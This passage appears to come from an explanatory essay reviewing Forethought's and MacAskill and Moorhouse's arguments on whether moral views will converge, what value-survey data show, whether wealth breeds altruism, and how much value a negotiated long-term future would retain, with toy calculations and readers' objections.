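Their optimism has some basis, because many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent AI could correct factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, and might let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom speculated that human brains are bad at philosophy and that even the best philosophers can barely do it.

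Forethought doubts that better reasoning would be enough to bring people into agreement. Part of today's agreement comes from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People who no longer needed one another's approval might drift apart. Forethought models this drift as a random walk in two dimensions from a common starting point. Each person's expected distance from the start grows with the square root of time, and the expected distance between two people is √2 times larger. A hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. But the model assumes that nothing pulls people towards the same views, which optimists dispute.

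Forethought's main argument covers both leading positions on whether moral facts exist. If moral realism is true, some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks. The correct view would then probably strike most people as strange, since nothing guarantees that it resembles what they already want. Some philosophers hold that believing something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people may choose not to learn truths that would motivate them to act against their interests. Others hold that a person can believe something is wrong without having any motive to avoid it. Everyone might then accept the correct view but not act on it, much as many people now believe they should give more to charity but don't.

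Now suppose antirealism is true, so there are no such facts to discover. A person can still aim at whatever she would want after ideal reflection, but she has to decide how to reflect, including how much to trust her intuitions when they conflict with simple theories, which arguments to accept, and how far to move from her present values. Two people who make these choices differently have little reason to expect the same result, even if neither makes a mistake.

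The argument makes full agreement look unlikely, but there are several good replies. One is that having an experience may be evidence of how valuable it is. Part of being in pain is wanting it to stop, so even antirealists might converge on whatever states of mind are most attractive to the beings in them. Forethought answers that people already value some experiences they find unpleasant, such as hard exercise and sad films, and that beings can desire things nobody would call good. Experimenters have induced mice, for example, to desire painful stimuli. These examples show that what attracts people now can differ from what they value, but they are weaker evidence about what people would value after a million years of thought.

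Some commenters told Forethought that, after reflection, they expected to want other people to get what they want, especially people who are now similar to them. Forethought compares this to a six-year-old who is sure that she and a classmate will always be best friends, because both people may change beyond recognition as they reflect. But such a preference would reduce the loss from a compromise even without full agreement. If a group with a linear view owns a tenth of all resources, and considers the use of the rest 30 per cent as good as its own best projects because other people are getting what they want, it retains 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 of the possible value instead of 0.10.

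A contributor to the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives a third reason for hope, expecting people to agree about questions like whether slavery is wrong and to go on disagreeing about questions like whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. Society can leave the second kind to individuals, which would work well for most of today's disagreements. A dispute between two utilitarians about the best possible experience is harder to classify. It looks like a difference in taste, but each of them cares about what fills every galaxy, so neither would be satisfied by the freedom to choose for herself.

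Forethought takes two very different scenarios seriously. In one, hardly any beings with different starting points ever agree. In the other, a good fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems converge on the same view because something about the world leads them to it. Forethought considers the popular middle position, that humans will agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, less plausible than either, since what humans have in common seems too vague to determine one best use of a galaxy. If this is right, a single average for the loss could be misleading, because the true share of value lost could be close to zero or close to one.

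### What surveys show

Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, adopted democracy and given women more rights, which might suggest that moral views are converging. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether national values have become more alike, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, took the average for each country, and measured how widely these averages were spread in each of the survey's seven rounds.

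The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, and it grew most for those about personal freedom and obedience. Between the first round and the last, it rose by 141 per cent on the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent on euthanasia and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis called obedience an important quality in a child. In the latest results, the figures were 18 and 49 per cent.

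The survey added countries over time, so the growing spread might only have reflected a more varied sample. To check this, Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. The researchers' other models also suggest that the divergence has slowed. Neighbouring countries became more alike, and disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend.

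This is good evidence that trade and wealth don't reliably bring agreement, but much weaker evidence that disagreement will be permanent. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average score for accepting homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half, but it could close again if Hong Kong is only changing more slowly. The survey also didn't cover what people would believe after long reflection, or whether they had any use for a distant galaxy, and two countries that disagree about divorce could still divide space with hardly any loss.

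Forethought mentions the study only in a note and says it has not vetted it. Its argument relies more on doubts about why views converged in the past. Liberal values may have spread because of historical accidents, because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that trade with each other have reasons to conform. None of these causes would clearly continue once human labour lost its economic value.

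### Whether wealth makes people more altruistic

If disagreement lasts, the next question is what people will do with their resources. People usually satisfy their own needs quickly, while someone who wants to help others can always help more. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent this with the utility function

U = f(x) + y

where x is what a person spends on herself, y is what she spends on altruistic aims, and f is a curve with diminishing returns. Suppose, for example, that f(x) = 200√x. As in the earlier model with ten billion people, she spends on herself until another dollar would be worth more to her elsewhere, which here happens at $10,000. With $20,000 she gives away half, and with $1 million she gives away 99 per cent. People millions of times richer than we are might therefore spend nearly everything on others, even if they cared about them only a little.

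But y can stand for anything with constant returns. A person might want more happy copies of herself, more shrines to her own image, more galaxies for their own sake, or more galaxy-sized works of art than her rival has. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that most resources will go to whichever wants are slowest to reach a limit, but they see no strong reason to expect those wants to be altruistic.

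They also point to how much billionaires give now. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. Billionaires give roughly $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of that income. This giving figure is estimated from the donations of people with more than $30 million. That group gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of its wealth, so billionaires would have given $40 to 50 billion if they gave in proportion to their wealth. Within rich countries, wealthier people may even give a smaller share of their money than others do.

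This is weaker evidence than it seems against the simple prediction that the rich will give nearly everything away. Billionaires reinvest most of their income, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that giving may be 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. This would put their total spending at $100 to 250 billion a year, so at least $550 billion of the assumed income goes back into investments. How that money is eventually used matters far more than this year's donations, since a billionaire who leaves everything to a foundation may give little while she is alive. On the other hand, much of what billionaires give goes to causes that have nothing to do with filling galaxies, and technology may offer them many new ways to spend money on themselves.

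Patience could also change how wealth is divided. Someone who wants to help people in the distant future has more reason to save than someone who mostly wants things now. If one group's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and another's by 4 per cent, the ratio of the first group's wealth to the second's grows about 120-fold over 500 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a patient person can be selfish or wrong about what is valuable, and that people may settle the most important questions long before such differences build up.

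### How much the right people would control

MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that if 1 in N people are altruistic when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences, who want as many galaxies as possible. If one person in 100 is altruistic, for example, altruists would be about a tenth of that group.

The factor of ten is a guess based on two opposing tendencies. Hardly anyone today cares about what happens on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists, which supports a higher factor. But reflection and great wealth could give many other people linear preferences, and the factor would fall to one if everyone came to have them. If all altruists have linear preferences, a factor of ten implies that about one person in ten has them.

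Even this share covers all altruists, who disagree widely among themselves. If the tenth in the example were split equally among ten groups with incompatible aims, each would have only 1 per cent. The guess is also about the share of people, not of resources. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that people with ambitious, large-scale values are overrepresented among the rich and among those who influence the development of AI, so their share of resources could be larger than their share of the population. It could also be smaller if people build AI systems with their own linear goals that compete for the same stars.

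As described earlier, Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* assumes that the correct view is linear, and that those who pursue it compete for distant galaxies only with rivals who want them for something else. It estimates that between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people would be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good. Of these, 10 to 50 per cent would reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 per cent of those who did would have started from the right intuitions. Multiplying the highest figures gives one person in four who would pursue the correct view, and multiplying the lowest gives one in a million.

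Such a wide range might seem useless, but in this model the rarity of these people hardly matters if enough people hold power. What matters is how common they are compared with their rivals. Let p be the proportion of people who pursue the correct view and q the proportion of rivals. If N people chosen at random share power equally, the expected fraction of value achieved is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

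The second factor is the probability that at least one of the N people belongs to either group. It is close to 1 when N is large, which leaves p/(p + q). This fraction is about 0.09 if rivals are ten times as common as people who pursue the correct view, and about 0.001 if they are a thousand times as common. Forethought thinks the two groups could plausibly be about equally common, because both need an unusual interest in distant places and times, but it has no data on either.

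The number of people with power matters when it is small. Forethought also considers the danger that one of them would destroy everything, for example by triggering a catastrophe that spreads through space. The table assumes that p and q are both 1 in 10,000.

| People who share power | Value achieved with no destroyers | Value achieved if 1 person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
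| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, so it gives the last column less weight. Together, its models suggest that the best number of people to hold power is between 10,000 and a million. Forethought suspects the true figure is higher, partly because the models leave out fairness. The models also assume that powerful people differ from one another as much as randomly chosen humans do. A hundred people who seized power together would probably be much more alike, and so even less likely to include anyone with a rare but correct view.

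### The figures that people have published

Several writers have put numbers on how good the future will be or how likely a good compromise is. These figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 per cent, later about 10, now 5 to 10 | Expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of what it could be | Judgement, revised in the light of new arguments |
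| About 5 per cent | Probability of a lasting division between people who want near resources and people who want distant ones | Product of four guesses |
| 0.99 for each side | Value retained under that division | Numbers chosen for a model |
| Below 0.10 | Value of the same division to a sceptical reader | Judgement, with no calculation |
| One part in 100 million | Value to one person if nobody's views converge | Assumption made for an argument |

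The first row shows how MacAskill's estimate changed. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He raised this to about 10 per cent because of the arguments about agreement and trade, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after closer study. He doesn't derive any of these numbers from a model.

His figure averages over every way the future could go if humanity survives, so it doesn't estimate how much value is lost through compromise. It includes futures in which a dictator decides everything, competition shapes the outcome without anyone choosing it, people carry out terrible threats, or everyone agrees on something false. If half of the probability belonged to futures without any compromise, and these were worth nothing, an overall average of 7.5 per cent would imply an average of 15 per cent for the futures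 with one. The same overall average could come from a small chance of a near-best future or from a mediocre future that is almost certain.

MacAskill uses the figure to compare ways of improving the future. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the future would then achieve 10 per cent of its potential, removing all risk to survival would gain 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. With a 95 per cent chance of survival and 5 per cent of potential achieved, it would gain 361 times as much. The ratio is therefore very sensitive to an estimate that rests on judgement. Making surviving futures as good as possible could also be much harder than removing the risks to survival.

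The 5 per cent in the second row comes from *Stratified Utopia*, which multiplies the probabilities of four conditions. Its author gives a 75 per cent chance that resources will go to whoever values them most, and a 50 per cent chance that mundane and exotic values will have comparable influence. The chance that the two will still want different resources is 45 per cent, and the chance that the division will last is 30 per cent:

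0.75 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.30 ≈ 0.05

The author calls this a naive multiplication and later told a commenter that the probability might be 5 to 10 per cent. The result is sensitive to the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each input would raise it to about 11 per cent, and dropping the condition that the division lasts would raise it to 17 per cent. The remaining 95 per cent may include good outcomes. If people with exotic values took control of everything, the second condition would fail, but those people might do very well.

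The most direct disagreement about the loss from a compromise concerns this division. The author thinks that each side could get 99 per cent of what it wants. The commenter who raised the conflict over wild nature replied that the proposed utopia would lose more than 90 per cent of the value in the universe. Neither figure is based on evidence. The author's figure follows from the assumption that each side values its preferred resources 100 times as much as other resources. The commenter gave no calculation, but expected human moral intuitions to diverge far more under unlimited power than the author does.

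The last row comes from Forethought's discussion of whether pessimists about agreement should simply seek power for themselves. Forethought imagines someone who holds a billionth of all power in a world where nobody's views converge. It supposes that the future will achieve one part in 100 million of what it would if she controlled everything. That is ten times her share of power, presumably because other people's choices are worth a little to her. Multiplying her power by a hundred would raise the total only to about one part in a million. Forethought argues that she should act mainly as if broad agreement were possible, because she could do much more good if it were.

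### An illustrative calculation

None of these figures says what a morally uncertain person should expect to lose from a compromise. A simple calculation shows how the different inputs combine, though every number in it is an assumption. Suppose that she is equally confident in two views. One is linear, and its supporters hold a tenth of all resources. The other is easily satisfied and retains 0.99. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on both views, the average retained is

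(0.10 + 0.99) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.55

If that gap matters ten times as much on the linear view, the average is

(10 × 0.10 + 0.99) ÷ 11 ≈ 0.18

Only the normalisation differs between the two figures. The next table varies the linear view's share as well.

| Share held by the linear view | Equal stakes | Linear stakes 10 times as high | Linear stakes 100 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
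| 1 per cent | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 10 per cent | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 50 per cent | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

If the stakes are equal, a small share for the linear view hardly affects the average, because the satisfied view contributes almost half a point regardless. If the linear view has much higher stakes, the average approaches the linear view's share. Someone who favours a scale with those higher stakes therefore has much more reason to care whether altruists hold a tenth of the resources or a thousandth.

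Two other assumptions matter as much. The first is that everything the other groups do is worthless on the linear view. If their projects were half as good as the best ones, the linear view would retain 0.55 instead of 0.10. The averages would then rise from 0.55 to 0.77 with equal stakes and from 0.18 to 0.59 with tenfold stakes. The second assumption is that disagreement lasts. A 20 per cent chance that everyone comes to agree on the correct view and achieves all the possible value would raise the average with tenfold stakes from 0.18 to about 0.34.

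Executed threats would instead reduce the value retained. If people used 1 per cent of resources to carry them out, and the linear view gave bads ten times the weight of goods, that view would retain nothing. The average would be 0.50 with equal stakes and 0.09 with tenfold stakes, even if the threats didn't affect the other view.

### Readers' objections to the estimates

Readers of the Better Futures essays have questioned both the reasoning behind such numbers and the scale itself, several of them in comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of *No Easy Eutopia*. One reader considered the argument that value is a product of many factors, any of which can ruin the result. If that is right, the reader pointed out, people who fix one factor will still get many others wrong, and might raise the future only from a ten-billionth of its potential to a billionth. The reader concluded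 that nearly all the value is in worlds where the argument is false and people systematically get things right, so preventing a disaster in one of those worlds would do far more good than fixing one factor in a world where the argument is true.

MacAskill replied that the objection depends on the number of factors. He agreed that it holds for a hundred, but said it might not hold for five. In the toy model where each factor averages 0.5, perfecting one of five raises the expected product from about 0.03 to 0.06. People might also improve several factors at once. The objection still affects how to read an estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, because a world with a hundred independent factors of this kind would fall far below that level. An average that high has to come mostly from worlds where success is much easier.

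In the same exchange, MacAskill repeated his objection to giving the gap between 0 and 100 per cent equal weight on every theory. He thinks equal weighting seems natural only because of the notation. This objection counts against the figure of 0.55 in the calculation above, but it doesn't settle which of the lower figures to use.

Another reader doubted the choice of the 99.99th percentile as the best feasible future, since on an extreme view most of the possible value might be in the top 0.01 per cent. Suppose that futures have a very fat tail, in which a future ten times as good is a tenth as likely. Moving the benchmark to the 99.999th percentile would then make the best feasible future ten times as good, so a compromise that had retained 0.10 of the value would now retain only 0.01. On a view whose value soon reaches a limit, the same move would make almost no difference.

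The value of extinction, the bottom of the scale, is uncertain too. A reader pointed out that extinction could be worse than nothing if it were violent and painful, or good if it came after a million or a billion pleasant years. The reply conceded that MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay should at least have specified extinction in the near term. On a linear view, the timing makes little difference, because a billion years on one planet are worth almost nothing next to billions of galaxies. But if a single flourishing solar system can nearly satisfy a view, those billion years might already be close to the best feasible future, and setting their value at zero would leave almost nothing for a compromise to gain or lose.

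Readers of *Stratified Utopia* objected to its method. The commenter who put the loss above 90 per cent said the essay had started from an appealing future and worked backwards to arguments for it. The commenter also expected a real war over values to end with one winner who kept everything, rather than with each side holding what it valued most. The author accepted the first criticism and agreed it would have been better to begin with the most likely future and then ask how desirable it was.
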